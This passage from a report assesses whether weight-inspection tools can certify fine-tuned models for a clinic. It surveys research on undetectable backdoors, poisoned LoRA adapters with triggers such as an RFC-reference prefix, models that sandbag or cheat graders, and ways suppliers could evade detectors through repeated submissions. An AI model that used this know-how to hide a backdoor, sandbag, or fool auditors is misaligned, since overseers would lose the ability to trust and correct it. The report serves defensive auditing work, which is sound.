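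A fair check of describers also has to allow for answers that vary by chance, so it needs repeated answers for both the original and the rewritten weights. Cha and colleagues asked two language models to identify shapes from printed weights. After the weights were rewritten, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% for one model and from 86.7% to 79.4% for the other. But even with identical weights, pairs of answers disagreed 13.3% and 16.7% of the time, and the test could not establish that the rewriting had changed the overall pattern of answers.

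These networks are tiny and store pictures, so the results do not show that a describer for language models can be made stable, but they suggest that "structurally unable" is too strong. It is more defensible to say that a tool calibrated on weights written one way can't be trusted on weights a supplier may have rewritten, unless someone has tested it on such weights.

### A standard form for LoRA adapters

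For LoRA adapters, a simple version of this problem arises from the many pairs of B and A that give the same ΔW. Han and colleagues solve it exactly with W2T, which converts every adapter to a standard form before a classifier sees it. They start by splitting each factor into perpendicular directions Q and a small matrix R:

B = Q_B R_B

Aᵀ = Q_A R_A

The change is then

ΔW = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

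The matrix in brackets is only r × r, where r is the rank. It has the same singular values as ΔW, and multiplying its singular directions by Q_B and Q_A gives the directions for ΔW. Every pair of factors with the same product therefore gives the same result, once a fixed rule sets the order and signs of the directions. In Han and colleagues' test, this method was 93 times as fast as decomposing the full matrix.

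The standard form made a large difference on adapters for an image generator, each trained on faces with particular attributes. W2T identified those attributes with an AUC of 0.90, while three readers of the raw factors scored between 0.49 and 0.61. On language-model adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions, W2T reached only 0.61. A stable reader may still miss most of what matters, as in the picture experiments.

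W2T also solves only part of the clinic's problem. It guarantees the same reading for the same ΔW on a fixed base, but Han and colleagues say it does not yet cover merged or combined adapters. A supplier who sends a complete set of weights can change more than how ΔW is factored. LoRAcles and detectors that use singular values already work from ΔW, so they have much the same protection and the same limit.

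Developers should test such protection instead of assuming it. Six months after the May finding, Boëlle and colleagues state that a describer attached to the model is naturally unaffected by some rewritings of the weights, but the introspection adapter was attached in the same way and failed. Boëlle and colleagues' robustness tests varied the rank, learning rate and length of training. These tests are useful because an honest supplier might vary the same settings, but they do not represent a supplier who is trying to pass the inspection.

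### Moving the trust boundary

The clinic can recover much of the value of a clean verdict by giving the supplier less control. For example, it could accept only adapters of limited rank for a base model it already holds. The supplier then can't alter the base, and a describer works with the same base weights that its developers used to train it. This should prevent the May evasion, which relied on control of the whole model, but no one has tested the rule. A supplier that trained a LoRA adapter could comply without extra work. However, the supplier would still choose every number in the adapter and might find another way to pass.

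If the clinic has to accept a complete set of weights, it could subtract the base model's weights, reduce the difference to the form its tool reads, and add only that reduced difference back to its own copy of the base. It would then inspect exactly what it runs. If this model no longer worked, the supplier's file must have contained something important that the tool had not read. The reason could be innocent, such as the supplier having trained all the weights, but the clinic would know that the verdict did not cover the original file.

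A stronger measure is for the clinic to train the model in-house or have a trusted provider do it. The supplier then hands over its data but never touches the weights, as Shenoy's team assumed. Some suppliers will refuse because the data are their main asset or contain patients' conversations. The clinic also needs signing and attestation to ensure that the model it runs is the one that was inspected. In-house training does not protect against harmful data that the supplier chose with the tool in mind.

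### Why access to the tool matters

Even without a special evasion technique, a supplier can keep making versions until one passes. Suppose a tool misses 10% of harmful fine-tunes and a supplier makes 20 versions of one. If the results are independent, the chance that the tool flags all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The supplier therefore has about an 88% chance of getting at least one clean verdict, and the clinic will see only the version that passed.

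The table below shows the effect on a 2% suspicion, assuming a 10% false-alarm rate and the same number of tries for honest and harmful suppliers.

| Tries allowed | Harmful suppliers who get a pass | Harmless suppliers who get a pass | Suspicion after a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.23% |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 0.39% |
| 5 | 41% | almost 100% | 0.83% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 1.8% |

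Real attempts are not independent. If the tool reliably detects the harmful behaviour itself, all 20 versions may fail. But a supplier who sees a score or a written description, rather than just a pass or fail, can use each result to improve the next version and may do better than these figures suggest.

The clinic can limit the supplier's attempts only if the supplier has no copy of the tool. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that an organisation could certify openly shared fine-tunes with a private describer. It could also limit the number of submissions, return only the verdict, and record every failed attempt, so that a pass on the fifth try can be distinguished from a pass on the first.

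Secrecy gives limited protection. A supplier could use the published data and code to train a similar describer to practise on, though no one has measured how often a fine-tune that passes one describer also passes another. Secrecy probably would not have stopped the May evasion either, since it did not need to be tuned to a particular adapter. Limits on access work best alongside control of the weights, because they address repeated attempts but not a method that works the first time.

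## Can inspecting weights certify a fine-tune, or only decide which to examine first?

A testing body that controlled the training run and kept its tool private might want to certify the clinic's intake model, not just give an opinion on it. A tool must meet a much higher standard for certification than for triage, because people who rely on a certificate don't repeat the test.

### What a certificate needs

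ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), an international standard vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, defines certification as attestation by a third party. Attestation means issuing a statement, based on a decision, that someone has demonstrated that the object meets specified requirements. The glossary of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, reproduces both definitions on its pages *Certification* and *Attestation*.

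A third party is independent of the object's provider and has no interest in using the object. The clinic has a user's interest, and a firm that audits on its behalf counts as acting for a user, so neither can certify the model in this sense. A company that trains, hosts and inspects a model is its provider. Under the standard, its own statement about the model is a declaration rather than a certificate, though the clinic may have good reason to trust it.

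These definitions cover every kind of product and service. A fine-tune from a supplier who may be working against the test needs something more specific:

- **A stated property.** "Safe" is too vague to test, and "free of backdoors" covers every possible input. "Leaves a stated allergy out of no more than 1 in 1,000 English-language summaries" is something an auditor could test. The standard also expects the requirements to exist before the audit begins.
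- **A stated class of adversary.** The certificate has to say what the supplier could control and what it knew about the test.
- **An error bound that holds against that class.** The miss rate has to stay below a stated figure for every supplier in the class, including the one who prepares best.
- **A body answerable for the statement.** Gaia-X's page on attestation includes the standard's note that such a statement does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. The clinic would need a contract that settles who pays if the certificate is wrong.

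The error bound is the hardest of these to supply. The *PEFTGuard* detector withstood several adaptive attacks, which is better evidence than most tools have, but those tests don't bound its errors under other attacks. A mathematical proof could, in principle, cover every attack, and theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which such a proof is possible.

### Backdoors that no inspection can find

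*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies a dishonest trainer who returns a classifier and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any input to make the classifier give the answer they want. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. Efficient means that the algorithm's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

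One of their theorems assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart, and no efficient tester can detect the backdoor just by giving the resulting model inputs and reading its outputs.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem about auditors who can read the weights covers far fewer models. It shows that random Fourier features, a way of training a network with one hidden layer, can be given a backdoor that nobody can detect efficiently, even with every weight and all the training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. They also proved a similar result for another kind of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

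"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. Its theorems support a weaker conclusion for a LoRA adapter on a known base. The theorem about backdoors that can't be detected by querying the model assumes the trainer can add new components to it. An adapter can only make a low-rank change to matrices that the clinic already holds, and the theorem doesn't establish that an undetectable backdoor would fit within such a change.

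The theorem about weights is even further from the clinic's case. It concerns a single layer of random weights that nobody trains further, whereas adapter training adjusts numbers across dozens of layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. If the hardness assumptions are true, the theorem still rules out an efficient weight test that works for every kind of model. A laboratory might have a test that works for rank-16 adapters on one base model, but it would have to supply its own evidence.

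The same paper also gives reason to doubt that training the supplied model a little more would disrupt a backdoor. Every network has an equivalent of similar size, one layer deeper, that gradient descent (the usual training method) cannot change. A supplier who sends a complete model could in principle send one of these. An adapter cannot add a layer to the clinic's base, so this result doesn't apply to it.

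### When a defender can win

A paper from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, gives the defender an easier job. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, do not require the defender to judge a model before anyone uses it. Their defender examines one input at a time while the model runs, and has to say whether that input is the trigger. They chose this version because of the undetectable backdoors just described. They define it as a game:

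1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known class F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but it may differ on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary input or f* with the trigger, each half the time, and says which.

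With unlimited computing time, the best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) × ε))

Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

Suppose adapters on the clinic's base had a VC dimension of one million. The defender could then be confident only against backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a million. At 200 interviews a day, the clinic would need almost 14 years to conduct a million interviews. The guarantee covers rarer backdoors because a function that differs from an honest one on almost no inputs has to be an unusual member of its class, and the defender can compare it with more typical members. A backdoor that fires more often may fall outside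 the guarantee, but ordinary testing is more likely to find it.

Whether a defence can run in realistic computing time depends on the class of functions. An efficient defence exists if an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples. But if one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, which includes nearly every function that a practical program computes. This form of obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

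These results can't support a certificate for the clinic's adapter. The defence works while the model runs, so it doesn't show that a file is clean. It also depends on the trigger being chosen at random, and the clinic's supplier would choose its own. Christiano and colleagues point out that an attacker who can choose the trigger could easily insert an undetectable backdoor. The negative result doesn't show that adapters are impossible to defend, either. Low-rank changes to a fixed base are a much smaller class than all circuits, and the theorem leaves open whether that class is small enough for a defence to exist.

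They also suggest a way around the negative result. A defender with access to the whole training process, including the data, might find the trigger despite obfuscation. In the example they use for their proof, detection becomes easy for anyone who has the secret the attacker used to build the function. They propose this as a research direction and do not prove it in general.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

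*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence that treats every model the same way, whether or not it has a backdoor. The paper compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers modulo n (like a clock with n hours), but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u. The program then adds the two results, which cancels u. It never receives x and y together, so an error at that pair doesn't affect the answer. If each of the three calls is independently right 85% of the time, one round is right at least 0.85³, or about 61%, of the time. The majority answer from 101 such rounds is wrong at most about 1% of the time.

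Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for models when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function (a combination of a limited number of strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree). In the linear case, the defender queries the model at random points on a line through the input of interest, extrapolates to that input, repeats this, and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas the number of examples needed to learn the function from scratch does.

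The proofs don't require trust in the supplier or access to the weights, but they do require that the model is accurate on average and that the correct answers belong to one of these families. The clinic could check the first requirement on a sample. The second is an assumption about the world, and the method fails for an intake assistant because there is no reason to think that the right summary of an interview is close to a linear function or a polynomial of the patient's words. If the model also reported a risk score known to be a weighted sum of ten answers, the method could protect that score, but the clinic could also compute the sum itself.

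Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real models. The clinic can't use them to clean an adapter now. But the results show that a backdoor can be removable even when it is impossible to detect, so a proof that detection is impossible doesn't settle whether the clinic can protect itself.

### Why an auditor can check a flag but not a clean verdict

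Suppose a describer reports that the intake model recommends one company's painkillers to patients with back pain. The auditor can write 100 interviews in which the patient mentions back pain and run both the fine-tune and the base model on them. If the fine-tune names the company in 60 summaries and the base model names it in 3, the auditor has confirmed the bias. This evidence doesn't depend on how the describer arrived at its report or how often it invents things.

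The auditor can't test a clean verdict this way, because it implies that the model behaves acceptably on every input, and no single conversation can confirm that. The auditor can only look for exceptions, which is what the tool was supposed to do. So a describer with a high false-alarm rate can still be useful when it reports something specific, but the auditor can trust its clean verdicts only as far as its measured error rates justify.

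A detector's flag is harder to check than a describer's, because an auditor can use a score of 0.93 to decide which model to examine but not which behaviour to try to provoke.

Failing to reproduce a reported behaviour is also weaker evidence than reproducing it. In the cipher experiment, the describer reported harmful compliance but never the cipher. An auditor who tested that report in plain English would have seen polite refusals and might have dismissed a true finding as a false alarm. The 2022 theorems include a more extreme case, the backdoor that questions can't detect. Without its key, even an auditor with all the weights can't efficiently find a single input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The clinic can't investigate every unconfirmed claim forever, so its decision rule should specify how much work such a claim deserves and what happens to the model in the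 meantime.

### Sorting a thousand adapters

Suppose a repository wants to examine 1,000 adapters closely but can't do them all at once. Twenty are harmful, and its tool wrongly flags 98 (10%) of the 980 harmless ones. The table compares the results if the tool misses 10% of the harmful adapters with the results if it misses 90% because their suppliers prepared for it.

| | 10% of harmful adapters missed | 90% of harmful adapters missed |
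|---|---|---|
| Adapters flagged | 116, of which 18 are harmful | 100, of which 2 are harmful |
| Adapters passed | 884, of which 2 are harmful | 900, of which 18 are harmful |
| Harmful share of those flagged | 15.5% | 2% |
| Harmful share of those passed | 0.23% | 2% |

With the better tool, the repository can find 18 of the 20 harmful adapters by examining 116. If it chose 116 at random, it would find two or three on average. The tool saves a lot of work even though most of its flags are false alarms.

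With the worse tool, the flagged adapters are no more likely to be harmful than the rest. The scan was wasted, but if the repository goes on to examine the other 900, it will still find the harmful ones. If it had certified those 900 instead, 18 of them would be harmful. That is 2%, the same share as before the scan, but users would have stopped checking for harmful adapters.

Triage can also make things worse by sending examiners to the wrong adapters. If every harmful supplier prepared well enough to pass, all 98 adapters the tool flagged would be harmless. A simple precaution is to examine a random sample of the passed adapters as well. If close examination reliably recognises harm, a sample of 50 has an 11% chance of turning up a harmful adapter when the tool misses 10% of them, and a 65% chance when it misses 90%. Finding one would therefore be a good reason to doubt the tool's stated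 miss rate, but finding none would be weaker evidence that the tool works, since that would happen about a third of the time even if the tool missed 90%.

Tools that read weights are also useful in triage because they can rank adapters as well as flag them. Han and colleagues used W2T to predict how well adapters for Llama 3.2 3B would score on a set of school science questions. On adapters it had not been trained on, W2T's average error was 0.32 percentage points, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one. The adapters were all trained on the same dataset with different training settings, so ranking them was easier than ranking adapters from strangers by how dangerous they are.

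They also used the reader to search for adapters that had learned the same task as a given one. The search averaged 65.7 on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 100, compared with 35.7 for a direct comparison of the raw weights. It did worse than the raw comparison on adapters for maths problems, scoring 25.0 against 33.4. A repository that found one harmful adapter could use such a search to decide which ones to examine next, though no one has tested it for that purpose.

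### What the tool builders claim

Shenoy and colleagues make the most confident claim, that introspection adapters are an effective and practically useful way to audit fine-tuned models. Their main evidence comes from an investigator agent that uses the adapter's answers as leads and then questions the model itself. An audit in the sense of the ISO/IEC standard measures an object against requirements fixed beforehand, while the agent looks for whatever might be wrong. Their results support the claim that the adapter helps an investigator. They also note that the adapter takes many resources to build but few to apply to many fine-tunes, which makes it well suited to triage.

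Yoshida and colleagues want only a lightweight first check, because full safety benchmarks take many resources, are incomplete, and are a burden to repeat for every new variant of a model. Their adapter barely beat a fixed guess in one of the tests described earlier, so a clinic could use the adapter's reports to decide what to test first, but it shouldn't skip a test because of them.

Han and colleagues warn against definitive judgments about a model's capability and intent as well as its safety. They worry that weight-reading methods could be used to profile and filter other people's adapters on a large scale. In the repository example, 98 of the 116 adapters flagged by even the better tool are harmless, so publishing the flags would mostly accuse honest suppliers. A repository can avoid this by using the flags only internally, to decide which adapters to examine first.

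Among the researchers who build these tools, Boëlle and colleagues come closest to proposing certification. They suggest that an organisation could keep its describer private, which is easiest to defend when the organisation also does the training.

### The best case for a narrow certificate

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) provides some theoretical support for this arrangement. Kaneko considers a supplier with a secret rule for which prompts trigger the backdoor. The rule can affect the model only through the labels in the training data, which determine which prompts are paired with the malicious response. The random seed and all other settings are independent of the rule, and the training prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts on which the backdoor will operate.

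Under these conditions, training the backdoored model means teaching it the trigger rule from examples. An auditor with as many labelled examples as the supplier used could repeat the training and get a model that recognises triggers as accurately as the backdoor does. So the supplier can't install a working backdoor this way if its rule is computationally infeasible to reconstruct.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as prompts. One trigger rule depended on whether the number in a single secret position was in the upper half of its range. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models told new triggers from other prompts with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the auditor's models did so with 85% to 93%. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. On that rule, both the backdoored models and the auditor's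 models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

The theorem assumes that the auditor already has examples of the trigger, and a clean verdict doesn't provide any. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose triggers from the backdoored model's weights. The tool produced good enough examples when the trigger required up to eight particular strings in the same prompt, but failed in some runs at nine strings and in most runs at ten. The search also used the exact malicious response, a fixed sentence, which the clinic would not know. The result removes one obstacle to reconstructing a trigger, but it doesn't show that an auditor can detect a backdoor.

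Kaneko finds that every known cryptographic backdoor depends on something other than labels, such as the randomness of training or direct changes to the weights, so the auditor should control these factors. A testing body that runs the training and picks its own random seed removes both. It can also prevent the supplier from crafting special training prompts by drawing the prompts itself and having the supplier write only the responses. The supplier would then find it hard to teach the model a rare trigger phrase, because the phrase would seldom or never appear in the prompts.

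Suppose an independent testing body did all this for the clinic's intake assistant. It would train a rank-16 adapter on a base it already held, then inspect the adapter with a private describer built to recognise favouritism toward drug companies. Shenoy and colleagues expect describers to be very good at detecting the kinds of failure included in their training, but their own describers still gave many wrong answers about new behaviours from families they had been trained on. The testing body would therefore have to measure the accuracy of its own procedure. It could have a red team, people playing dishonest suppliers, write slanted responses for 300 other adapters under the same conditions.

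If the procedure caught all 300, the certificate could state that the adapter showed no sign of favouring any of twelve named companies, and that the procedure misses at most 1% of slanted adapters like the red team's, with 95% confidence. It would cover adversarial suppliers who write responses to the testing body's prompts, submit once, and have no copy of the describer. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, a clean verdict would lower the probability of such favouritism from 2% to about 0.02%.

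The error bound would still cover only the strategies the red team tried. Narrowing what the supplier controls leaves fewer possible strategies, so a red team can try a larger share of them. But it remains a judgment to conclude from the red team's failure that every supplier in this class would fail.

Most of the assurance would also come from the controlled training rather than the inspection. The ISO/IEC standard distinguishes verification, which confirms claims about past events or results, from validation, which confirms that something is plausible for a particular future use. The testing body can verify which base model, prompts and seed it used, since it chose them. The describer provides evidence for the less certain claim that the adapter will treat drug companies fairly when it talks to patients, but none for claims about allergies, pain or refusals, which the certificate doesn't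 mention.

Such a certificate would need an expiry date. If the describer leaked, or if someone published a new way to evade tools like it, suppliers would no longer match the adversaries against which the testing body had measured the tool's miss rate. The body would then have to repeat the red-team test before certifying another adapter.

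## What do behavioural tests add to a clean verdict?

A behavioural test runs the fine-tune on chosen inputs and checks its responses. The clinic's staff could write 300 patient interviews that each mention an allergy, run the intake model on them, and check whether every summary includes the allergy. If all 300 do, the small-sample bound puts the omission rate at no more than 1%, but only for interviews like the ones the staff wrote.

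This adds more to a clean verdict the more often the fault would have appeared in the test. If a harmful fine-tune omits the allergy in a share q of such interviews, the chance that n interviews all look fine is (1 − q)ⁿ. A harmless fine-tune passes every time, provided the staff make no mistakes, so (1 − q)ⁿ is also the likelihood ratio of a clean test, harmful to harmless.

| When the fine-tune omits an allergy | Chance that 300 interviews reveal nothing | Suspicion of this fault, if it was 2% before |
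|---|---|---|
| In 1 interview in 20 | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| In 1 interview in 100 | 4.9% | 0.10% |
| In 1 interview in 1,000 | 74% | 1.5% |
| Only after a trigger that none of the 300 contains | 100% | 2% |

In the last row, the 1% bound is still true because the model does keep allergies in ordinary summaries, but the bound doesn't help, since whoever planted the trigger decides when it appears. Running 300,000 interviews without the trigger would leave the suspicion at 2%.

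A single summary can't prove a slight bias, so the staff would have to measure it over many summaries. They could write interviews in which patients rate their pain from 0 to 10, then compare each rating with the one in the model's summary. If the model lowers ratings by δ on average, with a standard deviation of σ, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 7.85(σ/δ)² interviews to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. For an average reduction of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 1, that is about 87 interviews. A small test can therefore find a constant bias that a describer might omit from its report, although even a very large test can miss a backdoor.

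### Guessing at the trigger

An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still try likely candidates. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (May 2026), Travis Lelle measured how well this works on adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The adapters classify messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are texts written to hijack an AI system. The poisoned adapters had learned to label any message harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard.

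Lelle tested 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones. Each poisoned adapter was trained on 546 ordinary examples plus 15 to 24 poisoned ones. The trigger worked 31% of the time on average with 15 poisoned examples and 94% with 24. Ordinary accuracy tests did not reveal the poisoning. On 116 normal messages, average accuracy was between 94.5% and 96.8% at every level of poisoning, and a clean adapter scored 95.7%.

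The behavioural detector puts each of 21 trial prefixes in front of known injections and counts how often the adapter classifies the result as harmless. The prefixes are the trigger, five other RFC references, five references to other technical authorities, five random phrases and five claims of authority. The detector uses two statistics, the average rate across all the prefixes and the gap between the highest rate and that average. For each statistic, the threshold was the lowest value that flagged none of the clean adapters.

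| Prefixes tried | Poisoned adapters caught by the gap | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, without any RFC reference | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

Removing the trigger made no difference because the backdoor also responded to similar text. In an adapter trained on 50 poisoned examples, RFC references it had never seen in training activated the backdoor 96% of the time, while references to other authorities with the same sentence structure did so only 17% of the time. That weaker response still helped the detector catch the stronger backdoors when no RFC reference was left. All the adapters it missed were trained on 19 or fewer poisoned examples, so their backdoors were less reliable.

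This method therefore depends on whether the auditor's guesses come close enough to the trigger, and it is hard to predict how close they need to be. When Lelle used the same training data on Llama 3.2 1B, the two strongest backdoors responded to almost anything that began with "per", including the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which worked at least 85% of the time. A second trigger on the Qwen model was worded as an administrator's authorisation, and almost nothing except close variants of it worked. When the prefixes did not include those variants, the gap was between 0.019 and 0.031 for three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so an auditor could not use it to tell them apart. The average flagged two of the three poisoned adapters and was borderline on the third.

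Other researchers have also found that inputs other than the exact trigger can set off a backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words set off every kind of backdoor it tested. *TokenScanner* (2026) uses this tendency to look for backdoors in adapters for image generators. It scans the model's whole vocabulary rather than a list of guesses, and its top candidates include pieces of the trigger and neighbouring tokens, most of which also set off the backdoor. The clinic could try every token in a similar way, but some backdoors need a longer phrase, as Lelle's second trigger shows.

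The four clean adapters are the weakest part of Lelle's study. The detector raised no false alarms on them because its thresholds were set above their scores. A fifth clean adapter from the same source would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than all four, and the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is about 53%. Given 5 misses in 30, a clean result would lower a 2% suspicion to 0.4% if the false-alarm rate were 20%, and to 0.7% if it were 53%. *TokenScanner* used 120 harmless adapters, trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones, for each kind of attack to which this check applied. With no false alarms on 120 adapters, the upper bound would be 2.5%.

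### Reading the weights of the same adapters

Lelle also tried to identify the poisoned adapters without running them. For each of the 196 changed matrices, the method divides the Frobenius norm of ΔW by the square root of rows times columns, to make large and small matrices comparable. It then takes the standard deviation of the 196 results. This standard deviation was higher in all 30 poisoned adapters, including every one that the 15 prefixes had missed, than in any of the four clean ones.

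The lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one. The backdoor detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues draws on the idea of measuring how far the largest singular values dominate the rest, but such measures had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64. Spectral entropy did better, reaching 0.92 in one group of matrices.

The thresholds don't carry over between ranks, but after recalibration the statistic again separated the groups perfectly at ranks 8 and 32, with three clean and three poisoned adapters at each rank. The adapter's settings file lists its rank, so the clinic would know which threshold to use.

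The statistic worked less well on other base models. On Llama 3.2 1B, it did little better than chance, while the average norm separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. On Qwen 2.5 7B, none of 19 statistics had an AUC above 0.70, and the best one caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any of the four clean ones. The main reason was the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. Poisoning shifted the statistic by 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters on the smaller Qwen model, but by only 0.26 times on the larger one, so variation between seeds hid the effect of the poison. Yet the larger model was easier to poison. Fifteen poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked 96% of the time, compared with 31% on the smaller model.

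Lelle kept the number of training steps and the choice of matrices fixed. An honest supplier might train for longer, and the study doesn't establish whether that alone would raise the statistic above the threshold. The behavioural thresholds transferred better to the two other base models. Without adjustment, they flagged all nine poisoned adapters tested on those models and passed both clean ones, though two clean adapters are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

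### Training a trusted model to imitate the suspect

An auditor can also search for unusual behaviour without guessing at triggers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start with a trusted model and train it to imitate the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

Σₗ ‖hₗ(reference, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²

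averaged over those prompts, where hₗ is the activation at layer l on the last token of prompt x. They then run both models on other prompts and rank these by how much the activations still differ. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference has no chance to learn what the suspect does there. The remaining difference should be largest on the trigger and on prompts related to it.

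One of their test models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They ranked 518 groups of ten prompts each. Prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, and prompts expressing an obsession with some other fictional series scored about three. None of these prompts was the trigger, but together they suggest that it combines Harry Potter with obsession. Another model turned romantic when users were emotionally vulnerable, and its high-scoring groups included the death of a parent and a serious diagnosis in the family. The clinic would want to investigate results like these.

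The table gives the quality of the rankings on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups are all at the top. It uses the version of the score that compares the direction of the activations.

| Suspect models | Ranking quality | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight with backdoors | 0.40 to 0.85 | 0.17 to 0.31 |
| One that sandbags on multiple-choice questions | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| One that learned to cheat automated graders | 1.00 | 0.14 |
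| Qwen 2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek 7B, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The backdoor and sandbagging results are strong. The DeepSeek result is only slightly more than one standard deviation above random order, and none of its top ten groups was relevant. The grader-cheating model's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because only one group was relevant and nearly all of the model's later training had concerned graded tasks. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a language model judged which groups were relevant.

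Arbitrary triggers are harder to locate because they have no related subjects. Two of the models had memorised a fixed string that made them comply with any harmful request. The highest-ranked groups were requests for dangerous information, which suggested that someone had tampered with the refusals, but the ranking did not reveal the string.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from the trusted model, using two sets of prompts and three penalty strengths. Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first. With the penalty, the backdoor worked at most 48% of the time. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

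That conclusion is too reassuring for clinical use, where a backdoor that omitted an allergy half the time would still be dangerous. In the version that worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group fell to 31st of 518, so an auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. The test also covered only one backdoor and one kind of countermeasure, and Haselhorst and colleagues call it preliminary.

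The method would suit the clinic in one respect, because the clinic already holds the base model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a trusted model from a different family instead, ranking quality on two backdoors fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. The clinic could also use real intake interviews as its ordinary prompts. The reference would then learn to interview patients, which should remove the most obvious change from the comparison, though no one has tried this. It would also learn any bias that appears in most interviews, so the comparison would miss a model that always played down pain, and the clinic would still need the simpler pain test to catch it.

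All 12 suspect models had something to find, so the results don't give a false-alarm rate. The clinic would need to rank the same prompts for honest intake models and look for groups of prompts that score highly only for the supplier's model. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove there is nothing to find.

### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples. With suitable prompts, such a model will often repeat a whole example, including the trigger and the malicious response. The scanner collects this leaked text, picks out recurring strings, and ranks them as possible triggers. The ranking uses each string's effect on the model's output probabilities and on its attention to other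 parts of the text, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The auditor doesn't have to know the trigger or the malicious response in advance, and the scanner doesn't retrain the model.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner of openly released models. The scanner needs the model's weights and its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. The clinic could therefore use it on a downloaded adapter, but not on a model available only through a supplier's website.

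*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. It also notes that the scanner mainly targets fixed triggers, has no formal guarantee, and may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. A recovered trigger is unusually good evidence of a backdoor because the auditor can type it in and see how the model responds. Failure to recover one is much weaker evidence that there is no backdoor.

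Haselhorst and colleagues tested the memorisation idea on their Harry Potter model, whose trigger is an attitude instead of a fixed string. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's sampling step. But when they ranked the texts by their own score, the relevant one came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An auditor could therefore sample texts from the model and use the score to choose which to read.

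### An audit against an opponent

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested human auditors who had to reach a verdict while other people tried to mislead them, which none of the experiments above did. At the UK AI Security Institute, a red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged unless the input contained a secret password, and three were harmless, though two of those had odd habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the sandbaggers, and could compare each model with a weaker one they knew was harmless.

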